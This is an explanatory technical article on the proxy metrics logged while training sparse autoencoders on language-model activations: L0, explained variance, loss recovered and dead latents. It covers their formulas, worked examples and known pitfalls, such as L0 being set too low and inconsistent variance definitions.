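# Metrics logged during sparse autoencoder training and what they miss

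## Sparse autoencoders and the numbers logged during training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one as a combination of a few entries from a long, learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, mostly apply SAEs to language models. Each unit of the SAE's hidden layer is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent matches a feature, a property that the language model represents, such as the text being in Arabic script or being a DNA sequence.

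Nobody can directly measure how interpretable an SAE's latents are while it trains, so training code logs four proxy metrics that are easier to compute. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces its activations. The dead-latent fraction is the share of latents that have stopped activating.

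### Activations and cross-entropy

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts at each position which token comes next. The network keeps a vector of numbers for each position. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries. An activation is any intermediate vector the network computes. SAEs can work on activations from the residual stream. They can also work on those from a layer's attention block, which moves information between positions, or from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position on its own.

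Next-token cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts the next token. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss at that position is −ln *p*, and the reported figure is the average over many positions. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 nats when the model gave the right token a probability of 100%, and about 0.69 when it gave 50%. An average loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token.

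Training on this loss can produce neurons that are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a toy calculation. The toy model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features is present at a time, and each feature determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the loss is zero when A is present and ln 3 otherwise, which averages about 0.82 nats. If it fires on both A and B, two candidates always remain, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two features, because its loss is lower. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

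Neurons of this sort are polysemantic. Another suspected cause is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. If that picture is right, we should look for more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, with only a few in use at any moment. An SAE is designed to learn such a set of directions.

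### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let *x* be an activation vector with *n* entries, and let the SAE have *m* latents, usually many more than *n*. The encoder turns *x* into latent activations *f*(*x*), and the decoder turns those back into a reconstruction *x̂*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Row *i* of the encoder matrix determines when latent *i* fires, and column *i* of the decoder matrix, *d*ᵢ, is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The reconstruction is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of these directions, *b*_dec + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. The function σ keeps every *f*ᵢ at or above zero, and latent *i* is active on a token when *f*ᵢ is greater than zero. Some versions subtract *b*_dec from *x* before encoding, which doesn't change what the metrics mean.

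SAEs vary enormously in size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on an MLP layer with 512 neurons. A year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

The training loss usually takes this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

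The first term is the squared reconstruction error. *S* penalizes the use of many latents, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of that penalty. Some designs include the auxiliary term to revive dead latents. For a given training method and number of latents, greater sparsity normally makes reconstruction worse, so neither score is very informative alone. An SAE with no active latents is perfectly sparse but outputs the same vector *b*_dec for every token, while an SAE free to use all its latents can copy its input without explaining anything.

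### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The original recipe uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all latent activations. It uses L1 rather than a direct count of active latents because a count would give the optimiser no gradient to follow. But L1 also penalises the size of each activation, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a feature is present. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that halving the encoder's weights and biases and doubling the decoder directions halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Implementations commonly prevent this by holding each decoder direction at length one.

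TopK drops the penalty. For each token, it keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 in advance.

BatchTopK keeps the *Bk* largest activations across a batch of *B* tokens, so *k* becomes the average number of active latents per token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that their SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with the fewest active latents included the marker that opens each sequence, which carries little information. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide ranking, so the result for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Bussmann and colleagues estimate the threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of a number of batches.

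JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold θᵢ. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The penalty *S* is the number of active latents. Neither the jump nor the count provides a gradient for the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an approximate gradient that is non-zero only when a value falls in a narrow window around θᵢ.

How to read the logged L0 depends on the activation function. With TopK and BatchTopK, the researcher sets the L0 of a training batch directly, while with ReLU and JumpReLU the researcher has to search for a λ that produces the desired value. To approximate 16, 32 and 64 active latents with JumpReLU on GPT-2 small, Bussmann and colleagues used λ values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008.

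### A training run, step by step

Much of the open code for training SAEs is in two libraries. SAELens, by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, trains SAEs, loads published ones and helps analyse them. The other, dictionary_learning, trains SAEs on top of nnsight, a tool for reading and editing a model's activations. The open-source software index ecosyste.ms lists Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller as the developers of dictionary_learning.

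SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* gives a sample configuration for a small run. It trains a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents on a one-layer model trained on children's stories. The run takes 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, or about 123 million tokens in total.

1. The language model reads some text, and the code stores the activations from the chosen layer in a buffer.
2. The code draws a batch of 4,096 vectors from the buffer, and the SAE encodes and decodes them.
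3. The optimiser adjusts the SAE's weights to lower the loss. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Every 30 steps, the code logs the metrics that it can compute from the batch in hand.
5. Every 20 logs, so every 600 steps, it runs a longer evaluation that includes the language model.

Over the whole run that makes 1,000 ordinary log entries and 50 evaluations.

L0 and explained variance are among the metrics that take little compute to log. L0 depends only on *f*(*x*), and explained variance depends only on *x* and *x̂*. All three values are already in memory after step 2, so computing the metrics adds only a few sums.

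Counting dead latents takes almost as little compute, but one batch is too short to identify them. The latents that Bricken and colleagues trained typically fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. A healthy latent at the rare end of that range would fire in roughly one of every 240 batches of 4,096 tokens, so a count based on a single batch would nearly always misclassify it as dead. Training code therefore tracks activity across steps. The trainer published by OpenMOSS, for instance, counts the tokens since each latent last fired.

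Loss recovered takes the most compute to log. The code runs the language model on a passage of text, replaces the activations at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstructions (known as splicing), and measures the loss of the resulting prediction. It also needs the loss of the untouched model and the loss under a destructive baseline, such as setting the activations to zero. This requires three passes through a network that may be far larger than the SAE. These passes can't use the buffer, because it holds individual vectors rather than intact passages. The extra compute is useful because squared error weighs every direction in activation space equally, while the later layers of the model do not. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with some remaining error may be missing exactly the features that matter most for behaviour.

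How the buffer works also matters for the metrics that take little compute. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so most implementations mix vectors from many documents. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts and shuffled them together. In *dictionary learning*, the buffer fills to capacity, supplies batches, and takes in new text once it is half empty. With fresh data, the code computes L0 and explained variance on each batch before the SAE has trained on it, so those readings are close to a test on unseen data.

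A run that replays stored activations loses that property. Bricken and colleagues considered it important never to repeat a vector, but *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports that beyond a certain number of unique activations, replaying the same buffer preserves both reconstruction and interpretability. Replay is tempting because storage is often the bottleneck. Anyone who uses it should also compute the metrics that take little compute on held-out text.

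### Why training relies on proxies

In supervised learning, a researcher compares the network's answers with labels. An SAE has no such labels, because nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) gives this as the reason the field optimises sparsity and fidelity instead.

Labeling even one latent takes a lot of work by hand. To test a latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues built a separate statistical score for whether text is Arabic, using the fact that the script has its own blocks of Unicode characters. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. This evidence is persuasive, but the test worked because Arabic script can be clearly defined by its characters. They concede that a comparable score would be hard to write for a latent about fantasy games.

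They also looked for a single metric that could serve the purpose test loss serves elsewhere in machine learning. They tried one from information theory, which rated an SAE as better the less total information was needed to describe both the SAE and the data. It failed in practice because runs with hundreds of active latents per token and low reconstruction error could score better than sparser runs, and the score did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked. In the end they relied on a combination of manual inspection, the number of live latents, how often latents fired, reconstruction error, and toy models with known true features.

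Automated checks, in which a language model writes an explanation of a latent and then predicts where the latent will fire, were too expensive to replace the metrics logged during training. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a naive simulation of 100,000 latents on a single context of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices. Models have since become far cheaper, but a metric that a training run logs a thousand times still has to cost very little each time.

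Sparsity and accurate reconstruction are reasonable goals. An explanation with five parts is easier to follow than one with five hundred, and an explanation that discards most of the activation leaves most of it unexplained. But an SAE could in principle achieve both without being interpretable. Gao and colleagues describe a hypothetical SAE with infinitely many latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every vector perfectly by memorising it, and would have no structure to interpret.

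### How the four numbers became standard

*Towards Monosemanticity*, which the AI company Anthropic published in October 2023, did much to establish which metrics later work logged. It plotted L0 against the language model's loss after splicing to show the trade-off between sparsity and performance, and it included histograms of how often each latent fired. It reported that its main SAE recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides, but warned that this percentage is probably an overestimate because removing the whole layer is a weak baseline. Later users of the metric did not always repeat this warning.

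Early in 2024 Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream, along with training code. The accompanying log, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, reports explained variance, calculated by dividing the squared error by the variance of the activations, alongside L0 and a cross-entropy score. Bloom used the same metrics to judge a faster method in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The new run took 3 hours to train 25,000 latents on 300 million tokens, compared with 20 hours for 50,000 latents on a billion tokens before. Bloom considered it a success because variance explained, L0 and loss recovered were similar. SAELens now logs sparsity, squared error, explained variance and dead latents to Weights & Biases, a service that plots training runs, so newcomers who follow the SAELens tutorial get these curves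 by default.

SAEBench, a suite of eight evaluations, grew out of dissatisfaction with that default. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, all trained with dictionary_learning. Loss recovered is one of the eight evaluations. Most of the others test possible uses of an SAE, such as finding a named concept in a single latent or removing one piece of knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact.

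## L0: how many latents are active

Over a batch of *N* tokens, L0, the average number of active latents per token, is:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x_t) > 0\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when latent *i* is active on token *t* and 0 otherwise. Code can compute L0 from two running totals. For example, the library behind AI Safety Foundation's *L0 norm* divides the count of active latents by the number of activation vectors. Despite the name, L0 isn't a true norm, because doubling every activation leaves it unchanged.

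### L0 and L1 can disagree

Many SAEs train on an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, while the researcher watches L0. Here are two possible codes for a token in an SAE with four latents:

| Code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 6 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 |

The first code has a lower L0 but a higher L1 than the second. Both numbers usually fall as the penalty coefficient rises, but a lower L1 doesn't guarantee that fewer latents are active.

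Researchers call the underestimation of activations that L1 causes shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, work out its size in the simplest possible case. The data have one dimension and one feature, so *x* is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The decoder weight is 1, and the latent outputs *a* when the feature is present. The loss on those tokens is

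$$(a-1)^2 + c\,a$$

where *c* is the penalty coefficient. The minimum is at *a* = 1 − *c*/2. With *c* = 0.2, the best activation is 0.9 rather than 1, and the loss is 0.19 rather than 0.20. L0 is the same either way, so it can't reveal the problem.

For a feature of strength *g* in *d* dimensions, with an L1 coefficient of *c* and the squared error averaged over dimensions, the best activation is *g* − *cd*/2. Every feature loses the same absolute amount, so weak features lose the largest share, and any feature weaker than *cd*/2 disappears. Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small open model, with *c* = 0.002 and *d* = 512, which would put that limit at about 0.51. The formula is only a rough guide to real SAEs. It implies that a feature's frequency makes no difference, but Wright and Sharkey found that frequently active latents needed more correction.

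In five of the six layers, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations. That comparison overstates shrinkage, however. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) show in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, an imperfect SAE produces shorter vectors even when it has no shrinkage at all. If its squared error is 19% of the squared length of the activations, its reconstructions will have about 90% of the original length. They propose a measure that corrects for this:

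$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

A γ of 1 means no uniform rescaling of the reconstructions would reduce the error, and a value below 1 indicates shrinkage. The calculation needs only *x* and *x̂*, so training code can log γ with as little compute as L0. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on a one-layer model, γ fell further below 1 as the penalty rose and L0 dropped. Comparing such SAEs at different L0 values therefore mixes the effects of sparsity with those of shrunken activations.

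Wright and Sharkey repaired part of the damage after training. They froze the encoder, added a scaling factor for each latent, and fine-tuned the decoder without the L1 penalty. Squared error fell by 9% and the harm to the language model's predictions by 24%, while L0 did not change. The Gated SAE, introduced by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, avoids most shrinkage during training. One part of its encoder determines which latents fire and another sets their sizes, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first part. At many sites in the models they tested, it needed half the L0 of a standard SAE to recover the same loss. Rescaling a standard SAE's activations achieved only a small part of that gain, which suggests that the L1 penalty also leads to worse latent directions.

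### The cut-off for "active"

L0 usually counts every latent with an activation above zero, so an activation of 0.001 counts as much as one of 50. Suppose that on some token 20 latents have activations above 1 and another 60 have activations between 0 and 0.01. L0 is 80, but a cut-off of 0.01 would make it 20. This matters most for ReLU SAEs, which tend to have a fair number of very weakly active latents. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues warn that L0 is quite sensitive to this noise. TopK and JumpReLU remove most weak activations, so comparing them with a ReLU SAE at equal L0 partly measures how each handles the weakest ones. Anyone who uses a cut-off above zero should report it along with the scale of the activations, since the same cut-off can exclude many more latents in one layer than in another.

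Some training methods replace the exact count with a smooth approximation, or soft count, that has a useful gradient but can be far from the true value. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes an SAE that learns the shape of its activation function and uses a soft count to hold L0 at a target. In one run, almost every latent fired on inputs where the encoder output was strongly negative, yet the soft count still matched the target. An extra penalty fixed the problem. A run that trains on a soft count should log the exact count too.

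### When the researcher chooses L0 in advance

With TopK, the logged L0 is normally *k*, which is 100 by default in SAELens' *Training SAEs*. A flat line at 100 confirms that the code works but gives no information about the SAE. However, the TopK code in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) picks the *k* largest encoder outputs and then sets any negative ones to zero, so L0 drops below *k* if some tokens have fewer than *k* positive outputs.

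L0 can become equally uninformative with other activation functions. L0 varies nonlinearly with the penalty coefficient λ, and the relationship differs between models, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026) adjusts λ during training until a smoothed average of L0 reaches a chosen target. The logged L0 then mainly shows whether the run reached its target, and the final λ is the value that training determines.

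BatchTopK's average L0 is always *k* during training, but it can differ at inference, when a fixed threshold determines which latents are active. Suppose *k* is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with activations 6, 5 and 4 and the other with 3.5, 3.2 and 1. Training keeps the four largest activations across the batch, so the average L0 is 2. If the threshold from earlier batches is 3, the activation of 3.2 also passes at inference and the average L0 becomes 2.5.

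The thresholded form matches the batch-wide selection only on average, and only on text similar to the training data, although *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the two equivalent. The way code estimates the threshold can add to the difference. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the threshold is a moving average that starts at step 1,000 and gives each new batch a weight of 0.001, so it lags behind as the SAE's parameters change. A published L0 for a BatchTopK SAE should come from the thresholded version, because people will use that version.

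Researchers can also change L0 after training. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) tested TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at L0 values they were not trained on. BatchTopK reconstructions kept improving as L0 rose from 128 to 512, although the largest *k* in training was 128. The same paper trained a single SAE at many sparsity levels at once, and at L0 values up to 128 this SAE matched or beat SAEs trained separately for one level. For results like these, an L0 figure is ambiguous unless it is labelled as the training or inference value.

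### What the average hides

Averages hide variation between tokens, as in the BatchTopK SAE that used one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. They also hide variation between latents. Let *p*ᵢ be the activation density of latent *i*, the fraction of tokens on which it fires. Swapping the order of the two sums in the definition gives

$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i$$

L0 is the sum of all the latents' densities, and very different sets of densities can have the same sum. For example, an SAE with 16,384 latents has an L0 of 64 if every latent fires on one token in 256. It also has an L0 of 64 if 64 latents fire on every token and the other 16,320 never fire, although the SAE is then effectively a small dense code.

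An activation-density histogram shows how firing is distributed across latents. It plots how many latents fall into each range of log₁₀ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a large text sample on which latent *i* fires. The scale is logarithmic because densities span several orders of magnitude. A cluster at the far right means that some latents fire on a large share of tokens, while a separate cluster at the far left means that many rarely or never fire. The left side of the plot partly reflects the sample size, because a latent that fires on one token in a million may never fire in a sample of a million tokens.

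Wright and Sharkey's SAEs, which had 2,048 latents each, illustrate the problem. L0 was similar at layers 3 and 5 (45.5 and 49.8), but 422 latents never fired on the dataset at layer 3, compared with only 72 at layer 5. When Wright and Sharkey sorted the latents by density, most layers showed an abrupt jump between a well-used group and a group that was essentially dead.

The right side of the histogram matters more for L0. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 50,000 latents that each fire on one token in 100,000, so a few dense latents can account for much of the total. Karvonen and colleagues list uninterpretable high-frequency latents among the problems that researchers may miss if they check only reconstruction at a given sparsity.

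### Is a lower L0 better?

Researchers proposing new SAE designs usually plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the design with the lower L0 at equal quality. Karvonen and colleagues don't consider this comparison sufficient, because an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could do best on it without explaining anything.

Suppose the activations contain ten independent features, each present half the time at a fixed strength. An SAE with one latent per feature has ten latents and an average L0 of 5. An SAE with one latent for every combination of features has 1,023 latents and an average L0 just below 1. Both reconstruct the data perfectly. The second is sparser, but none of its latents represents an individual feature.

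That objection depends on the SAE having many more latents than there are features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that a low L0 can cause problems even when the SAE has exactly the right number of latents.

### Why too low an L0 mixes features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's first toy model has five features with mutually orthogonal directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is present 40% of the time, so an input contains two on average. They call this average the true L0. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated.

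A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. A second SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, so a bad starting point could not explain a bad result. The first feature tended to be present when the other four were, and during training the latents for those four each moved away from the correct solution by picking up some of the first feature's direction. When the correlation was reversed, so that the first feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the same latents picked up a negative amount of its direction. The latents did not mix features when there was no correlation.

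This happens because an SAE limited to too few active latents has to leave out some features that are present, and it can reduce the resulting reconstruction error if its active latents also include features that are likely to occur with the ones they represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example with two features of strength 1 and one active latent per input. The first feature occurs alone 40% of the time, both occur together 40% of the time, and neither occurs 20% of the time.

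- A latent that matches the first feature exactly has no error when that feature is alone. When both are present, it misses the second entirely, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4.
- A latent that points partly towards each feature, in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, has an error of 0.31 when the first feature is alone and 0.08 when both are present. The average is about 0.15.

They also prove a more general result for a simplified SAE with no biases, whose encoder and decoder share the same directions. Whenever some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use, the correct solution isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so small changes to the latents can always reduce that error. The proof does not fully explain the experiments. Its formula always mixes in a positive amount of the missing feature, while the trained SAEs mixed in a negative amount when features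 were anticorrelated. The difference probably arises because the trained SAEs have a decoder bias, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature. Each latent then only has to correct for that feature being more or less common than usual.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18 on a larger toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. The SAE trained at 11 recovered every feature. The one trained at 18 still learned many correct latents, but at 5 the low L0 affected every latent. They then built an SAE by hand from the true features and restricted it to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 samples, this SAE had a squared error of 4.88, while the SAE trained at 5 had a lower error of 2.73 despite its wrong latents.

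At every L0 below 11, the trained SAE had lower error than the correct SAE, so anyone choosing between them from the standard plot of sparsity against reconstruction would reject the correct one. A better optimiser would not help, because the wrong latents give a lower loss.

The damage can also be hard to undo. An SAE whose L0 fell gradually from 20 to 11 learned the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end. The common practice of raising the sparsity penalty gradually from zero is safer, because L0 starts high and comes down.

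### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a sign of mixing that doesn't depend on knowing the features. They use the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions overlap. Two otherwise orthogonal latents that each contain 0.3 of a third feature have a cosine similarity of 0.09. In the toy models, *c*_dec was lowest at or near the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

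They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at a range of L0 values on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens per SAE. As an independent check, they used a benchmark of over 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept from a few latents. In both models, *c*_dec rose sharply when L0 was low. Sparse probing worked best around an L0 of 200, just above the point where that rise began.

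At higher L0, Llama had a clear minimum, as in the toy models, while layer 5 of Gemma had a long, shallow region with no obvious best value. In layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. L0 had a modest effect on probing in that layer, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) roughly between 0.78 and 0.84 across the whole range.

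An earlier result from the Gated SAE paper suggests the same. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues kept the decoders of trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with a search algorithm that picks a good set of latents for each input, so they could test every decoder at the same L0. With ten latents allowed per token, decoders from standard SAEs trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than those trained at about 10. They suggested that weakly active latents might have inflated the training L0. Another possible explanation is that the sparser SAEs mixed features together.

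If the L0 estimate of 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is right, many published SAEs are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked the SAEs listed in both SAELens and Neuronpedia, a site for browsing latents, and found that most had an L0 below 100. They suspect this helps explain disappointing results from steering, in which researchers amplify a latent to change a model's behaviour. Amplifying a mixed latent changes several features at once, in combinations that may never have occurred in training.

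### Is there a "correct" L0?

The toy experiments are strong evidence that L0 can be too low, but it is much less clear whether a real SAE has one correct L0. In the toy models, every feature is a direction in activation space, and the experimenter decides how many there are. For a real token such as "Canada", the number of features depends on how finely one divides the concepts. A model might represent "country" and "North America" separately, or use a single direction for North American countries.

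The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width, so a value found for one width may not suit another. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 toy features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. Even at that L0, the latents were not fully clean.

Even at a fixed width, a single average L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so L0 may have been too low for the first group and too high for the second. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which may be why it did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

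Researchers also disagree about how to judge which L0 is best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rely on sparse probing, while Karvonen and colleagues found that different tasks favour different sparsity levels and recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. The Gated SAE results suggest that the best L0 also depends on the training method. In the decoder test, the best Gated SAE, with an L0 of about 20, performed about as well as the best standard SAE, with an L0 of about 99. But that test measured how well the language model kept predicting text, so it can't show whether either SAE had the right latents.

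Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present *c*_dec as one signal among several, more useful for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding an exact optimum. Using it requires training several SAEs at different L0 values. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during a single run, which worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real language models. They think *c*_dec is most useful in fields such as biology and chemistry, where there may be no labelled concepts to probe for.

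## Explained variance: several formulas under one name

Explained variance equals one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. This definition doesn't specify whether to sum the errors before dividing, or which mean to subtract when computing the variance. Researchers have made these choices differently, and the same reconstructions can score 74.5% under one formula and 99.5% under another.

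Here is an invented example with four tokens in three dimensions. The mean activation is (0, 0, 10).

| Token | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared distance from mean | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0, 10) | (9, 0, 10) | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | (−10, 0, 10) | (−9, 0, 10) | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 10) | (0, 0.29, 10) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 10) | (0, −0.29, 10) | 1 | 0.5 |

The next table applies five formulas to these tokens. *N* is the number of tokens, *n* the number of dimensions, μ the mean activation, *e*ₜ = *x*ₜ − *x̂*ₜ the error on token *t*, and *ē* the average error vector.

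| Label | Explained variance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | $1-\dfrac{\sum_t \lVert e_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t-\mu\rVert^2}$ | 98.5% |
| (b) | $1-\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_t \dfrac{\lVert e_t\rVert^2}{\lVert x_t-\mu\rVert^2}$ | 74.5% |
| (c) | $1-\dfrac{1}{n}\sum_j \dfrac{\sum_t e_{tj}^2}{\sum_t (x_{tj}-\mu_j)^2}$ | 74.5% |
| (d) | $1-\dfrac{\sum_t \lVert e_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t\rVert^2}$ | 99.5% |
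| (e) | $1-\dfrac{\sum_t \lVert e_t-\bar{e}\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t-\mu\rVert^2}$ | 98.5% |

The score for (c) leaves out the third dimension, which never varies and would give zero divided by zero.

Formula (a) is the conventional definition, the R² of ordinary statistics extended to vectors. An SAE that reconstructs its inputs perfectly scores 100%, one that always outputs the mean scores 0%, and a worse one scores below zero. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) use this formula in *Aligned Training* to evaluate a method that ties each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) also uses it, under the name R².

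### Averaging ratios instead of dividing totals

In the example, tokens 1 and 2 account for 200 of the 202 units of squared distance in the denominator of (a). The SAE loses half of what distinguishes tokens 3 and 4 from the mean, but those tokens contribute only 2 units, so the loss barely affects the score.

Formula (b) computes a ratio for each token and averages the ratios with equal weight. The four ratios are 0.01, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.255. Formula (a) also averages these ratios, but it weights each token by its squared distance from the mean, so token 1 counts 100 times as much as token 3.

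A drawback of equal weighting is that a token very close to the mean can dominate the average, because its denominator is tiny. If token 4 had a squared distance of 0.01 instead of 1 and its squared error stayed at 0.5, its ratio would be 50. Formula (b) would then give about −1,160%, while (a) would still give 98.5%.

The two formulas can also rank SAEs differently. Suppose a second SAE has squared errors of 4, 4, 0.1 and 0.1 on the original four tokens. It scores 95.9% under (a), below the first SAE's 98.5%, but 93.0% under (b), well above the first SAE's 74.5%.

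If the code applies (a) to each batch, averaging the logged values gives a mean of batch ratios, a formula intermediate between (a) and (b). With thousands of well-mixed tokens per batch, this mean is usually close to (a). As batches get smaller, each ratio depends on fewer tokens and the mean starts to become unstable, as (b) is.

Formula (c) computes a separate FVU for each entry of the activation vector and averages them, as (b) does for tokens. An entry that hardly varies therefore counts as much as one that varies widely, which may be useful when a few entries supply most of the variance. But the result depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the first two axes of the example by 45 degrees, each new axis has 101 units of squared distance and 1.5 units of squared error. The score under (c) then rises from 74.5% to 98.5%, even though the activation and error vectors haven't changed.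 Formulas (a) and (b) use only lengths, so rotation doesn't affect them.

### Which mean to subtract, if any

Formula (d) is what remains of (a) when the code forgets to subtract the mean. The average squared length of the activations equals their variance plus the squared length of the mean, so

$$\text{FVU}_{d} = \text{FVU}_{a}\cdot\frac{V}{V+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

where *V* is the variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean. The error in the score therefore depends on how far the mean is from zero. In the example *V* is 50.5 and the squared length of the mean is 100, so (d) reports only about a third of the true FVU. An SAE with no active latents, whose bias equals the mean, would score 66% under (d) without distinguishing any token from any other.

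This mistake occurred in one of the first widely used SAE releases. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reported that the SAE at layer 1 explained 98.37% of the variance. Samuel Marks re-evaluated it with separate code and got 92%. Reading Joseph Bloom's code, Marks noticed that it squared the activations without first subtracting their mean, which would inflate the score. Bloom agreed that the centring was missing, but after adding it, he got very similar results, so the bug probably wasn't the main cause of the gap. Marks's own figure rose to 95% on OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had trained on, and the two evaluations also used passages of different lengths.

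Formula (e) subtracts a mean from the errors as well. It is easy to write by accident, because a library's variance function subtracts the mean of whatever it receives. The result ignores any constant offset in the reconstruction:

$$\text{EV}_{e} = \text{EV}_{a} + \frac{\lVert\bar{e}\rVert^2}{V}$$

In the example, the errors on tokens 1 and 2 cancel, as do those on tokens 3 and 4, so (a) and (e) agree. If the SAE instead output 12 rather than 10 in the third dimension for every token, the total squared error would rise from 3 to 19 and (a) would fall to 90.6%, but (e) would stay at 98.5%.

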